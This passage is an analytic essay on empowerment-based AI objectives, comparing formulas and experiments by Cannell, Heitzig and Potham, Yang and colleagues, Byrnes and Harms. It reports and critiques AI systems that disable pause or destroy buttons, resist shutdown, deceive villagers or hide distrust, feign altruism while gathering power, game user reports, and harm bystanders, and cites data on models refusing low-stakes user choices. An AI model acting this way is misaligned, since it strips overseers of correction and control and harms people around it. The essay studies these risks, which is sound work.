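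Adding up everyone's power doesn't solve this. Suppose a wife and husband can each choose among four jobs, so each has 2 bits of channel capacity. If the husband starts choosing for both of them, he has 16 combinations, or 4 bits, and she has none. The total is still 4 bits, so an AI that maximised the total would have no reason to prefer the equal marriage.

### What happened to bystanders

In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (later retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens to a second person when an assistant tries to empower only the first. They built small grids containing an assistant, a user and a bystander, with programs playing both people. Each person earned a reward for reaching a goal square, and in some grids they had to touch a key first. Both could stand on the goal at once, so neither had to lose for the other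 to win. The assistant didn't know about the goal and learned only from the user's power, which the researchers estimated in four ways, including AvE's variance measure and a count of the states the user could reach.

In one grid, the user started trapped in a corner. The assistant pushed a box to one side, which gave the user more room but shut the bystander in a hallway. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way without touching the box. It was also able to pull boxes, but it never pulled this one back.

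The bystander lost power in three other grids too. In one, the assistant could only push boxes, and it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In another, the assistant had no body and could move any box from a distance. In the third, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. Nobody had rewarded it for freezing the bystander, but the more it did so, the more power the user had. The bystander's losses were statistically significant in all four grids with all four measures.

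The researchers then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the goal. An assistant maximising the user's estimated channel capacity reduced the bystander's power in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was inside the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box. The high share is weak evidence of how often this would happen in homes or hospitals, because every version had the same walls and narrow hallway. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the layouts by hand and that the harm depends on a bottleneck of this kind.

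Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's power largely fixed the problem. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander's power rose in 52% and didn't change significantly in the rest. But the user earned less reward than with an assistant that served only the user, while the bystander earned more. Yang and colleagues treat this as a serious drawback, because the assistant is meant to serve its user. They also expect the method to become harder with many bystanders, since the assistant has to know what each of them can do. Adding up people's power also has the weakness shown earlier, when it gave the two marriages the same score.

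### Humanity as one agent, or every agent

Cannell accepts that his proposal still needs a way to combine different people's interests. One option is to treat humanity as a single agent and maximise its power. Another is to empower every agent except the AI, weighting each by how much evidence there is that it is an agent. He thinks human altruism works roughly like this, and that children sometimes feel sorry for an object because they think of it as an agent.

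Treating humanity as one agent gives minorities no protection, because a single agent has no internal conflicts to settle fairly. A couple, for example, can produce the same 16 combinations of jobs no matter who decides. A country that silenced a minority might even score higher if the remaining citizens then found it easier to act together. Animals and AI systems would matter only if they were useful to humanity. Future people would matter as the later life of the same agent, but the AI could sacrifice one generation if that made humanity more powerful afterwards.

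Weighting by evidence of agency would include animals, with a dog presumably counting for more than a beetle. If an insect counted for a millionth as much as a person, insects would together outweigh humanity, because there are far more than a million of them for every person. AI systems might get large weights, since one that makes plans and argues for them shows more evidence of agency than a newborn baby. An AI scored on the weighted total could also raise its score by building more agents to empower.

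Some people would do badly under this option. A prisoner in solitary confinement has so little power that she does very little anyone can observe, so an AI that relied on behaviour might give her a low weight. It might also give a low weight to a minority it rarely observed. People who don't exist yet have left no evidence at all, so the AI would have to predict them.

Cannell also considers calculating the weights from how much people care about one another, much as a search engine can rank web pages by the links between them. This reflects that people want good things for others as well as for themselves. But a person nobody cares about would get very little weight, and so would a group that the majority despised.

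### A formula that favours the weakest

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that gives more weight to those who have less. Their AI first calculates each person's individual power, I, from the goals she could reach. It then calculates

P = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−ξ × I))

where ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. People with little power add a lot to the sum, and a large sum makes P low.

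With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each contribute 1/4 each to the sum, so the sum is 1/2 and P is 1. If one has 1 bit and the other has 3, the sum is 1/2 + 1/8 and P is about 0.68. If the spouses' bits stand for their individual power, the equal marriage scores 1 and the one in which the husband decides everything scores about −0.09.

The formula for P, like the one for I, follows from a set of conditions. P must stay the same when two people swap positions or when someone with unlimited power is added. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise P, as long as the stronger person doesn't end up with less than the weaker one. These conditions don't determine the value of ξ.

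Heitzig and Potham prove that when ξ = 1, if one person falls from 1 bit to none, no gain to one other person who starts at 1 bit can offset the loss. Before the fall, each person adds 1/2, so the sum is 1. Afterwards, the person who fell adds 1 and the other still adds more than 0, however powerful they become, so the sum is always higher and P is lower. They chose ξ = 1 in 2025 for this reason, and they compare it to the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights.

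This protection is weaker than a right, because it disappears when two other people gain enough. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking one person's last choice raises that sum if it leaves the other two with more than 2 bits each, which means more than four reachable goals each. The protection also fails when a stranger starts with no choices, because an AI could then take the woman's only choice to give the stranger slightly more than she lost.

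A larger ξ protects her against gains to more people. If k others all start at 1 bit, their gains can't make up for her loss as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is three people when ξ is 2 and 1,023 when ξ is 10. To protect her against gains to everyone else on Earth, ξ would have to be about 33. But at that setting, the AI would also cut everyone else down to 2 bits to raise one person from 1 bit to 1.2.

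People with many options would notice much less of this. When ξ = 1, the AI can make up for taking one of a person's many options by giving two more to someone equally well off, or five more to someone who already has twice as many. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to split money equally if each extra pound adds about the same amount of power. It might give everything to one person if small shares were nearly useless, as with a medicine that works only if someone takes the full course.

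The formula has not been tried in Yang and colleagues' grids, and Heitzig and Potham's own experiment had only one simulated person. But suppose that the trapped user has 1 bit and the bystander has 3:

| What the assistant does | User | Bystander | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.68 |
| Pushes the box and blocks the hallway | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1.68 |
| Steps aside | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2.42 |

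An AI that maximised P would step aside. Heitzig and Potham also suggest using their measures as a limit, so that an AI serves its user but may not reduce people's combined power in the long run. The user could then keep a devoted assistant, but the assistant would also be allowed to block the hallway, because P would still rise.

### Settings that are moral choices

Heitzig and Potham call ξ and the formula's other settings normative, meaning these settings express judgements about what ought to happen. They admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme. Someone who cared more about people's total power would choose a ξ close to zero, and no experiment could show either choice was wrong.

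The formula also determines how much future power counts relative to present power. Heitzig and Potham require power to count for more when it comes earlier, so the AI's discount factor has to be below 1. Even at 0.99 a year, a lack of power a century from now counts for 37% as much as the same lack today. Anyone who thinks a person's date of birth shouldn't affect how much she matters would have to reject this requirement.

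Comparing people year by year can also hide an injustice. Suppose one of two sisters has to care for their father each year, and that year she has 1 bit of power while her sister has 3. P is 0.68 every year, whether the sisters take turns or one does all the work for thirty years. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that combines each person's power across all the years of her life and then compares lives. With ξ above 1 and no discounting, that version would favour taking turns. They chose the yearly comparison mostly for practical reasons.

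The choice of who counts has even larger effects. Heitzig and Potham write the formula for a fixed set of people and warn that deciding who counts as human and comparing populations of different sizes may both cause trouble. For example, a couple with 2 bits each has a P of 1. If they have a baby who starts with 0 bits, the baby adds 1 to the sum and P falls to −0.58. When the child grows up and also has 2 bits, P rises only to 0.42. An AI that added people to the set at birth would therefore count having the child as a permanent loss, unless the child made the parents more powerful.

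Including the child in the set from the start reverses the result. While she doesn't exist, she has 0 bits, and P is −0.58. When she grows up, P rises to 0.42. An AI using this set would have a reason to bring as many possible people into existence as it could. Averaging over people instead of summing would make P the same for two people as for three, if each had 2 bits. But an average would break the condition that adding someone with unlimited power changes nothing, and the AI could raise it by preventing the births of people likely to have less power than others.

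Death raises the same problem. If the AI removes dead people from the set, P goes up whenever someone dies, and most of all when that person was powerless. If it keeps them in the set with 0 bits, death counts as a loss.

Cannell's posthumans would make this harder, because they might copy themselves. If every copy counts as a person, someone could make a thousand copies with no power, and each would add 1 to the sum, while a woman with 10 bits of power adds about 0.001. An AI maximising P would put nearly all its effort into helping the copies, so a faction could get most of its help by making enough of them.

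Animals are outside the set. The AI would protect a dog or a forest only because of what people could do with it or might want for it. AI systems are outside the set too, so P doesn't fall if an AI becomes far more powerful than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham think this could happen by accident, for example if an AI shares research findings that only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether this would be a problem while people were also gaining power.

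### Does counting every goal avoid choosing values?

Heitzig and Potham draw on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they can do and be, rather than by their income or satisfaction. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could have chosen to eat. The approach supports the idea that options matter and explains why a person might value one she never uses.

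A common objection is that people can do countless things, most of them trivial, so somebody has to decide which capabilities matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list that includes bodily health and control over one's political surroundings. Sen preferred to leave the choice to public debate. Either way, the list expresses values, and an empowerment goal was supposed to work without them.

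Heitzig and Potham agree that such lists are hard to compile. They respond by counting any condition of the world that a person might want, so that nobody has to judge which ones are important. This has an advantage for minorities because it includes things that a majority's list might leave out, such as the ability to keep a small religion's holy days.

But giving every goal the same weight is also a judgement about value. By this measure, a powerless man gains as much from the power to decide where his wife lives as from the power to decide where he lives himself. P would count her loss as well, but it would give her control over where she lives no more weight than his. Sen's approach at least allows people to say that some powers are not worth having. Heitzig and Potham say they have not yet studied how people's influence over one another's power should count.

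Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the AI's goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which would avoid collecting data about each individual. Language models have probably learned about common goals in much more detail than rare ones, so the minority's holy days could count for as little as the home village did beside 500 models of car.

How finely the AI divides goals matters more when it compares people. Suppose it distinguishes 64 musical careers but only four kinds of farming. A musician who could have any of those careers has 6 bits, and a farmer who could do any kind of farming has 2. With ξ = 1, the farmer adds 16 times as much to the sum, so the AI has a strong reason to help the farmer first. If a programmer then divides farming into 64 kinds as well, the two add the same amount, although neither person's life has changed.

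Dividing every goal into the same number of parts would do no harm, because it would add the same number of bits to each person's score. But it is hard to tell whether two people's goals are equally finely divided. "Runs a dairy farm" and "plays second violin in an orchestra" are each a single entry, and the obvious way to decide whether they should be is to ask farmers and musicians which differences matter to them.

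## Could the goal be built into an AI, and could people still correct it?

Even if people agreed on a formula for human empowerment, developers would still have to make an AI pursue it. They would also want a way to stop or change the AI if they had made a mistake. Cannell thinks anyone able to build a very powerful AI could give it this goal fairly easily, and that people would then not need to correct it.

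### One change to a selfish machine

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell compares a selfish AI with an altruistic one, both more capable than any human. Each AI learns a model of the world, uses it to predict possible futures, and locates itself and other agents in each future. A component then estimates how much power an agent has in each future, and the AI plans towards the futures with the highest estimates. This component receives the AI's own future state in the selfish AI and the future states of others in the altruistic AI, while the rest of the design can stay the same.

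Cannell supports this with four statements, and says that at least one must be true:

- Plans for different goals don't converge on gaining power in realistic environments.
- A built-in drive for approximate empowerment isn't useful for highly capable AI.
- Such an AI won't learn models of itself and others.
- The difference between an altruistic and a selfish AI comes down to whose empowerment it pursues.

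He finds the first three hard to believe, which leaves the fourth.

A commenter replied, correctly, that all four could be false and that the essay gives no compelling argument to the contrary. An AI might learn to run companies by trial and error, gather money and allies because they help with nearly everything, and have good models of itself and its rivals. If another laboratory had also shown that a built-in empowerment drive works well, the first three statements would be false. But the AI that runs companies would have no component that estimates empowerment, only many learned habits, so nobody could make it altruistic by changing one input.

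Cannell could answer that he has a particular design in mind, since he explains in the comments that empowerment is the selfish AI's core goal from the start, not one it learns. The fourth statement is true almost by definition for that design, but developers may not build AI that way. Ellis and colleagues, for instance, used an estimate related to empowerment to choose training examples for their coding assistants, but the finished assistants simply continue text.

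Even with the changed input, Cannell expects that an altruistic AI will probably still need some drive for its own empowerment, at least to get started. Developers would have to make sure that this drive never outweighed the altruistic one.

He argues that nearly every technical objection to an AI that empowers humans applies equally to one that empowers itself. This argument is less convincing for the problem of identifying the right agent. A selfish AI that mistakenly counts a rented data centre as part of itself can still become very powerful, but an altruistic AI that mistakes a chatbot trained on a woman's letters for the woman may empower the chatbot instead of her.

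Cannell accepts that if the two designs are so similar, research on one will advance the other. The similarity also means that a programming error or a thief could make an altruistic AI selfish by changing the same input back.

### What training produces

Byrnes doesn't think developers can simply choose a goal and install it. They follow some training procedure and get an AI with some goal, which he calls Y. He expects Y to differ from empowerment, because he doesn't believe training can ever be that precise. He therefore thinks developers should ask whether Y is what people want, rather than asking separately whether empowerment is a good goal and how close they have come to it.

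Suppose developers reward an AI each month if the woman reports having more options than before. The AI might learn the goal of giving her more options, or the goal of getting her to report more. During training, the easiest way to get a good report may be to give her real options, so both goals would produce the same behaviour. A more capable AI might find it easier to persuade her that she has options than to provide them.

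In a comment on Cannell's essay, Byrnes describes a similar problem with human sympathy. Someone upset by another person's helplessness can feel better by helping, but also by not thinking about that person or by deciding that the person doesn't matter. Byrnes doesn't know how to make an AI with this kind of aversion reliably choose to help.

The AI's concept of empowerment may also be too vague to serve as its goal. Byrnes, for example, wouldn't know how to empower a pet turtle. Someone with a trillion dollars could buy the turtle a lake, hire guards for it, or pay scientists to give it human intelligence. Everyday examples of people helping people don't show which of these is right.

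Byrnes recommends writing the goal as a formula, and Heitzig and Potham have done so. A formula makes the goal more precise, but the AI still has to calculate its value from a learned model of the world. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model, particularly of how people behave, and so lead to wishful thinking. For example, an AI that came to believe the woman never made mistakes would give itself credit for options she couldn't use.

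Cannell's main suggestion for connecting an AI's motivation to the right concept is correlation-guided proxy matching, his "current best vague guess" about how the brain does this. He thinks people are born with crude detectors for things such as body shape and symmetry. These respond at the same moments as the richer concept of an attractive person that the brain learns later, so the brain can attach desire to the learned concept. Developers could similarly write a crude detector for people gaining power and use it to identify the better concept that the AI has learned. The risk is that several learned concepts may match the detector. For example, a person who receives the keys to a house gains options, but she is also pleased and grateful, so the AI might end up seeking gratitude instead of empowerment.

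He also suggests searching a trained AI for the parts that represent other people and their power, then using those parts directly as the goal of the next AI. This depends on interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what the parts of a trained network represent.

To test the result, Cannell would use "simboxes", simulated worlds with no connection to the outside. The AIs in them wouldn't know what a computer or a simulation was, so they couldn't suspect a test. Byrnes strongly supports such tests but wants them to check a theory that already predicts good behaviour. He worries that the AIs' ignorance makes the simulation unlike the real world, and that the same training might produce a good AI in one and a bad AI in the other. Cannell replies that people born in the year 2000 have much the same basic motives as people born 2,000 years earlier, and that a good training method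 should cope with changes of that size. But an AI that learns about computers also discovers that it is software, which someone can copy, edit or delete, and people who learn about computers discover nothing comparable about themselves.

### Identical behaviour for thirty years

Cannell concedes that selfish and altruistic AIs would at first behave very similarly. Both would seek power for themselves, because an AI with more resources can later do more for itself or for others. He calls this probably bad news, since people would find it very hard to tell the two apart from the AIs' words or actions.

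Suppose an AI can make the woman's savings of 100 grow by 10% a year, while she could manage only 5%. If its goal is for her to have as much as possible in thirty years, it should keep control of the money until the last day and then give her about 1,745. Handing it over after ten years would leave her with only about 688. A selfish AI would also keep control for thirty years and invest in the same way, so the two AIs' accounts would match until the last day, when the selfish one would fail to pay her.

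She could test the AI by asking for some money early, but a selfish AI could pass the test at little expense. Paying her 5 in year three would reduce its final fortune by about 66, or less than 4%, and might persuade her to trust it for another 27 years.

Cannell hopes that people could tell an altruistic AI from a selfish one by inspecting its workings, by mathematical proof, or by using simboxes in which the two kinds would start to behave differently sooner. In the real world, he expects this to happen when it becomes possible to copy human minds into computers. An altruistic AI would support the copying and help the copied minds grow more capable, but a selfish one probably wouldn't, whatever it claimed. By then, either AI might be too powerful for people to stop.

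Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers can misjudge even much simpler aims. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-5 mini was instructed not to anonymise records, and some runs included comments urging it to disobey. A developer who had seen only the runs without those comments would have thought that the instruction controlled its behaviour. The study didn't look inside the models, so it provides little evidence about how well interpretability tools might work. But nothing in it suggests that the agents were trying to hide their aims, as a selfish AI would have reason to do.

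### Asking twice and making promises

If developers can't be sure what goal an AI has, they have a strong reason to make it corrigible, meaning that it lets the people responsible correct it, pause it or shut it down. Cannell disagrees because he thinks corrigibility is useful only if the AI starts with the wrong goal, so it adds nothing if human empowerment is a sufficient goal.

This would be a good reason to leave out corrigibility if people could know that the goal was right, but they would have to decide whether to include it before they knew. A pause button wastes a little time if somebody presses it by mistake on a well-designed AI, but leaving it out of a badly designed one could lead to permanent harm. Cannell also says that corrigibility may or may not be useful for designs that mix empowerment with learned human values. His own proposal became such a mixture when he added a model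 of people's short-term wants.

Heitzig and Potham think that an AI with their objective would be largely corrigible without anyone adding corrigibility as a separate goal. They support this with small mathematical models, including the one in which the AI asks a person to confirm an order. If she fails to confirm at any point, they start again. The AI chooses the number of confirmations that gives her the best chance of getting what she wants, allowing for delay.

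With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, that number depends on how often she makes errors:

| Chance of an error at each step | Times she must give the order | Her capability for each goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.86 |
| 48% | 2 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 |

Asking the person helps most when she makes frequent errors but is still right more often than not. At a 50% error rate, her answers contain no information, so the AI might as well act at once. The AI always obeys eventually, because an order it never carried out would give her no power.

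In the model, every error is an independent slip, like pressing the wrong key. If the woman orders the AI to sell her house because she has read a false report about flooding, she will confirm the order however often it asks. Asking again also doesn't correct the AI's own mistakes.

Heitzig and Potham also expect their AI to make binding promises. They prove that if the AI can bind itself, and the person is perfectly rational but unsure what it will do, it can do no better than promise to follow the plan it would have followed anyway. The AI loses nothing by promising, and the person can rely on the promise when making her own plans. For example, if the AI promises to pay any medical bill within a day, she can book an operation without first saving up for it.

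But such a promise makes the AI more predictable without improving its plan. If it was going to resist being shut down, it would promise to resist. The proof also assumes that a promise can bind the AI, and unbreakable promises would make it harder for programmers to correct a mistake they found later.

### A button that works if nobody presses it

Heitzig and Potham's model of shutdown has one button that pauses the AI and another that destroys it, and the AI decides whether each button works. In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power in the rest of her life while the AI is helping her and 90 while it isn't. A working button adds 1 bit because it gives her one more option. The AI compares this gain with the 10 bits she would lose whenever she used the button.

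The loss from a pause is temporary. Heitzig and Potham find that, with a discount factor of 0.99, the AI leaves the pause button working if it expects the human to use it in fewer than about one period in eleven. Destroying the AI would make the loss permanent, so for most settings the AI disables the destroy button.

The figure of one in eleven seems too high. In the proof, the penalty for low power is the number of bits raised to a negative power, but in the objective that the same paper derives, the penalty shrinks by a constant factor with each extra bit. If the settings for inequality between people and between times are both 1, each extra bit halves the penalty, so losing 10 bits makes it 1,024 times as large. The AI would then leave the pause button working only if it expected her to use it less than about once in 1,000 periods. If its help added 5 bits, the limit would be about 3%,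 and at 2 bits it would be about 34%.

On either calculation, the AI is less willing to be paused when it believes its help is more valuable. That belief comes from the same model of the world that people might need to correct. Suppose the AI has made a serious error, so that the woman has 80 bits with its help and 90 without, but it still believes its help gives her 100. It will count a pause as a loss of 10 bits when she would gain 10. If she notices that something is wrong and starts pausing it often, it will have more reason to disable the button.

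Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They are unsure whether this is undesirable, because the AI would refuse only when doing so increased people's total power. But the AI can act only on its own estimate of that total.

As a possible safeguard, they also suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will break down, act randomly or even start reducing people's power. This is mainly meant to keep people from depending on the AI too much, but it might also give the AI a reason to leave the destroy button working. However, an AI that had already gone wrong could disable the button, unless it had earlier made a binding promise not to.

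Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the AI might also deceive people about one another. Suppose ten villagers could repair a bridge together, but each will come only if the others do, and each correctly expects the others to stay at home. If the AI tells each of them that the other nine are coming, they will all come and repair the bridge, so the AI's objective would favour the lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for any difference between what people believe about each other and what the AI believes about them. Without such a penalty, the AI could also raise its score by hiding from the woman that her neighbours had begun to distrust it, if knowing this might lead her to pause it.

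### Making correction the goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that corrigibility should be an AI's only top-level goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. The AI's overriding objective would be to empower particular people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. Ram Potham has worked on both approaches, as he is also Heitzig's co-author.

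This AI would also empower people, but mainly to control the AI itself. If the woman wrongly suspected it of stealing and ordered it to shut down permanently, it should explain the evidence and then obey. An AI with Heitzig and Potham's objective would probably have disabled the button already, because it would expect pressing the button to leave her worse off.

Harms warns against combining corrigibility with other top-level goals, because an AI with another goal has a reason to resist any correction that interferes with that goal. Heitzig and Potham's shutdown model illustrates the problem. Its AI assigns 1 bit of value to the woman's ability to pause it and 10 bits to its other work for her.

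He also argues that getting corrigibility slightly wrong would be less dangerous than getting a full set of human values slightly wrong. A slightly flawed corrigible AI might still report its flaw and let people fix it, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values would try to keep them. But a corrigible AI obeys its principals whether or not they are good. Heitzig and Potham's AI would at least count what a tyrant's victims lost, while Harms relies on responsible people being in charge.

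Harms has since found serious faults in his own work. He had proposed a formula that measured a person's power by subtracting one imagined case from another. An AI could raise its score by making the subtracted case as bad as possible. In that case the person's actions match her values, as they normally do, so the formula rewarded the AI for ruining the world. He now recommends the formula only as an example of what to avoid.

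He is also less confident that developers could start with a nearly corrigible AI and improve it step by step. A small change to a network can greatly alter its behaviour, and even a slight improvement in behaviour might require a completely different network.

Manipulation is a problem for this approach as well. One commenter imagined an AI finding images that could change a person's preferences as if by hypnosis. The AI would need to treat her new wishes as damage, not as a correction to obey. An AI that mistook them for a correction would behave perfectly until it became clever enough to find such images. An AI that was too quick to see damage might ignore a real correction from someone who had honestly changed her mind. Harms agrees that this problem is probably the hardest part of defining corrigibility.

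In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed from his proposal, and he was looking for collaborators. Experiments could show whether training makes an AI more willing to accept correction in the situations researchers think to test, but they could miss faults that appear in other situations. Harms compares this difficulty to repairing an engine that makes a grinding noise. The noise may stop while the fault remains, but a mechanic can check by driving the car. Developers can't safely check a very powerful AI this way, because a hidden fault could do irreversible harm on the first real trial.

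## Is it more dangerous to specify values or to aim at empowerment?

Testing may not reveal every fault in a very powerful AI's goal, so developers would want a goal that does little harm if they get it slightly wrong. Cannell thinks a description of human values is a poor choice because mistakes in it grow as people's values change, and a powerful AI might stop anyone from replacing the first version. A bad law usually does limited damage because a later parliament can repeal it. If nobody could replace an AI's goal, the future would depend on how well its makers understood human values when they switched it on.

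Cannell doesn't explain how the errors would grow, which matters a great deal. Suppose nobody updates an AI's picture of a woman's values for 25 years. If her values move by 1 unit a year in a random direction, the typical gap grows with the square root of the time, to 5 units. If her values also tend to return to a settled temperament, losing a fifth of their distance from it each year, the gap levels off at about 1.7 units. But an initial error of 1 unit that grew by 10% a year would reach almost 11. Errors compound like this only if they cause further errors. For example, the AI might wrongly move her to a city where she makes friends and forms opinions that its old picture doesn't cover.

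### When every goal is equally likely

Cannell's answer to this growing uncertainty is to plan for a very broad spread of possible future values, which he equates with maximising empowerment. With a fixed list of goals, the spread is broadest when they are all equally likely. He doesn't prove this equivalence, and in one comment under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* he says only that the two approaches seem "equivalent or similar".

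For goal-attainment power, he is nearly right. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that this measure can be read as a person's chance of success when every goal on the list is equally likely. With N goals, no discounting and an exponent ζ of 1, the formula becomes

power = log₂ N + log₂ (average chance of reaching a goal)

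Raising this score is the same as raising the chance that a person reaches her goal if that goal is drawn at random from the list. With ζ set to 2, as Heitzig and Potham prefer, the AI would instead raise the chance that she reaches it in both of two separate attempts.

The equivalence fails for channel capacity, the original measure of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant maximising channel capacity can choose controls that give a person broad influence over things that none of her possible goals require, and reject controls that would let her reach every one of those goals. So even if the assistant knew nothing about her goals, that wouldn't justify maximising channel capacity.

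An AI may also never be that ignorant. Suppose the woman might want any of ten lives at sixty, one of them in her home village. The AI can buy the village house now, which secures that life and rules out the others, or it can keep five of the other nine open. If all ten are equally likely, the house has a 10% chance of suiting her, and the five options have a 50% chance of including the life she wants. But if the AI is 90% sure she will want the village, and the remaining 10% is spread evenly, those chances become 90% and about 5.6%. Keeping the five options open is the better choice only if the AI's confidence in the village is below 5/14, about 36%.

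An AI that counted options would choose the five in both cases. That makes sense when the AI knows almost nothing about her, but otherwise it ignores what the AI knows.

This comparison treats every failure as equally bad, but Cannell is warning about disasters. Suppose that getting the life she wants is worth 1 to the woman, having the five options but not getting that life is worth 0, and being trapped in the village against her will is worth −10. The AI should then buy the house only if it is more than 91% sure that she wants it, so at 90% it should keep her options open. This argument for caution is better than the one from equal likelihood because it works even when the AI has a good idea of what she wants. But the AI has to know which mistakes would be terrible for her. If the village house were the only place where her dying father could live with her, keeping her options open might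 be the terrible mistake.

### Descriptions that can change

A description of someone's values doesn't have to be final. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues introduced in 2016, the AI keeps learning what the person wants. In the usual set-up, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it, the person has one goal from the start, only she knows it, and the AI updates its beliefs about it after each of her actions.

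This set-up assumes that a person's goal never changes, so the AI will misread someone who changes her mind. Suppose it starts at even odds on whether the woman's religion matters most to her, and each year she behaves in a way that is four times as likely if it does. After fifteen years, the AI will put the odds at about a billion to one in favour of religion. If she then loses her faith, and each year's evidence is just as strong in the other direction, the AI will need another fifteen years to return to even odds. If its designers had allowed for a 2% chance each year that she would change, it would have needed only three.

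*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that does allow for a person's goal to change from one moment to the next. The robot shares control with the person, who may want to open an oven and then pour coffee. But it can infer only the goals on its current list of candidates, and the number of possible goals is potentially infinite. If an AI's list didn't include adopting a child abroad, it might mistake the woman's visits to an adoption agency for an interest in charity or travel.

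Quicker learning doesn't help an AI tell drift from an honest change of mind either. If a cult recruited the woman, the AI that caught up with her loss of faith in three years would start serving the cult just as quickly. Uncertainty gives some protection against lock-in, since an AI that isn't sure what she wants has a reason to keep listening to her. But if it puts the odds that it's right about what she wants at a billion to one, it has almost no reason to keep listening.

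In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the ideal that Cannell appealed to in the debate about suicide. An AI following it would act only on wishes that people would share if they were better informed. This deals with drift more directly than an assistance game, because the AI would have to work out how people would change their minds with better knowledge and reflection. It could also correct errors that nobody has noticed yet. An AI that slave owners built in 1776 to serve their stated values would have preserved slavery, but one that served their extrapolated values might have opposed it.

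Nobody knows how to do this calculation, though. A person's reflection might also lead to different conclusions depending on which arguments she heard first, so whoever chose the order would partly determine the result. And if the AI did the calculation once and never revised the answer, any mistake would be permanent. Repeating the calculation would help only if the method was sound or people could still change it.

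If Cannell is right that a correct version would pursue something close to empowerment for people in general, the two proposals will rarely lead to different actions. But this depends on his disputed claim that the plans of patient agents converge.

### Written principles and what models choose

AI developers in 2026 use the more practical method of writing down principles and training models to follow them. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) describe three versions in *Positive Alignment*. In constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers against a list of principles, and developers train it on the results. A model specification sets out how a model should behave, and character training tries to instil traits such as curiosity and honesty.

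Developers can rewrite these principles for the next model, so a mistake needn't last, provided somebody notices it and people can still retrain or replace the AI. Control over the principles also gives a few companies a great deal of influence, since more than a billion people use AI systems directly each month. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that a system meant to help people flourish can contain hidden judgements about how to live and push everyone towards the same few values. They want users and communities to choose what their AI pursues. One person might choose an AI that simply follows instructions, and another might choose one that holds her to her long-term plans.

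Revision can also be a source of drift. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, tested 27 models from six families to see which of five values they favoured. The values were safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity, and each of ten scenarios set two of them against each other. In one, a user with little savings has had a bad day at work and wants a letter resigning immediately. The model can write the letter, which counts as autonomy, or explain the risks first, which counts as helpfulness.

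The researchers gave each model 21 wordings of every scenario and asked each one twice with the answers in a different order. They counted only the choices that stayed the same. Autonomy's share of those choices was lower in the newest version than in the oldest in five of the six families, by about 4 percentage points on average across all six. Autonomy featured in four scenarios, two with high stakes and two with low stakes, and the share of choices that favoured it in those scenarios changed as follows:

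| Family | Low stakes, oldest to newest | High stakes, oldest to newest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 33% to 28% | 10% to 14% |
| GPT | 23% to 0% | 17% to 0% |
| Gemini | 29% to 0% | 35% to 0% |
| Llama | 14% to 0% | 2% to 0% |
| Grok | 31% to 33% | 0% to 41% |
| DeepSeek | 67% to 3% | 0% to 5% |

Mitic and colleagues conclude that the decline is concentrated in the low-stakes scenarios, where the average fell by 22 points, compared with less than 1 point in the others. But the high-stakes average stayed flat mainly because Grok rose by 41 points. Without Grok, the high-stakes average fell by 9 points and the low-stakes average by 27. The decline is still larger where safety matters less, which makes it harder to explain as sensible caution.

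The 1,649 American adults who answered the same questions cared more about autonomy than the models did. It was the top value for 19% of them, but for none of the 23 models whose answers were consistent enough to compare. In the other low-stakes scenario, about satire, 74% of people chose autonomy, while most models chose the alternative.

The evidence for a trend is moderately good. A comparison of only the oldest and newest versions showed no difference clearly beyond chance (p = 0.375), but with six families it had little power to detect one. A second test used the order of all the versions, and a pattern this strong would appear in only about 1.3% of random reorderings. The main weakness is that the whole low-stakes result depends on two scenarios, one about resigning and one about satire. In the resignation scenario, even the helpfulness answer ends with the model writing whatever the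 user decides on. The researchers also tested the models without special instructions from users, and users might have been able to get more autonomy by asking for it.

Mitic and colleagues measured what models chose but didn't compare it with the companies' published principles, so their results don't show whether the companies intended the change. The researchers suspect that regulation, benchmarks and fear of bad publicity pushed the companies in the same direction, but they can't show it. If they are right, values can drift through a series of revisions that each seemed reasonable to the people who made them. The results are not evidence of lock-in, because the models changed considerably within a few generations and Grok moved the other way. An empowerment goal could drift in the same way, since the same companies could adjust its settings under the same pressures.

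### Empowerment is also a specification

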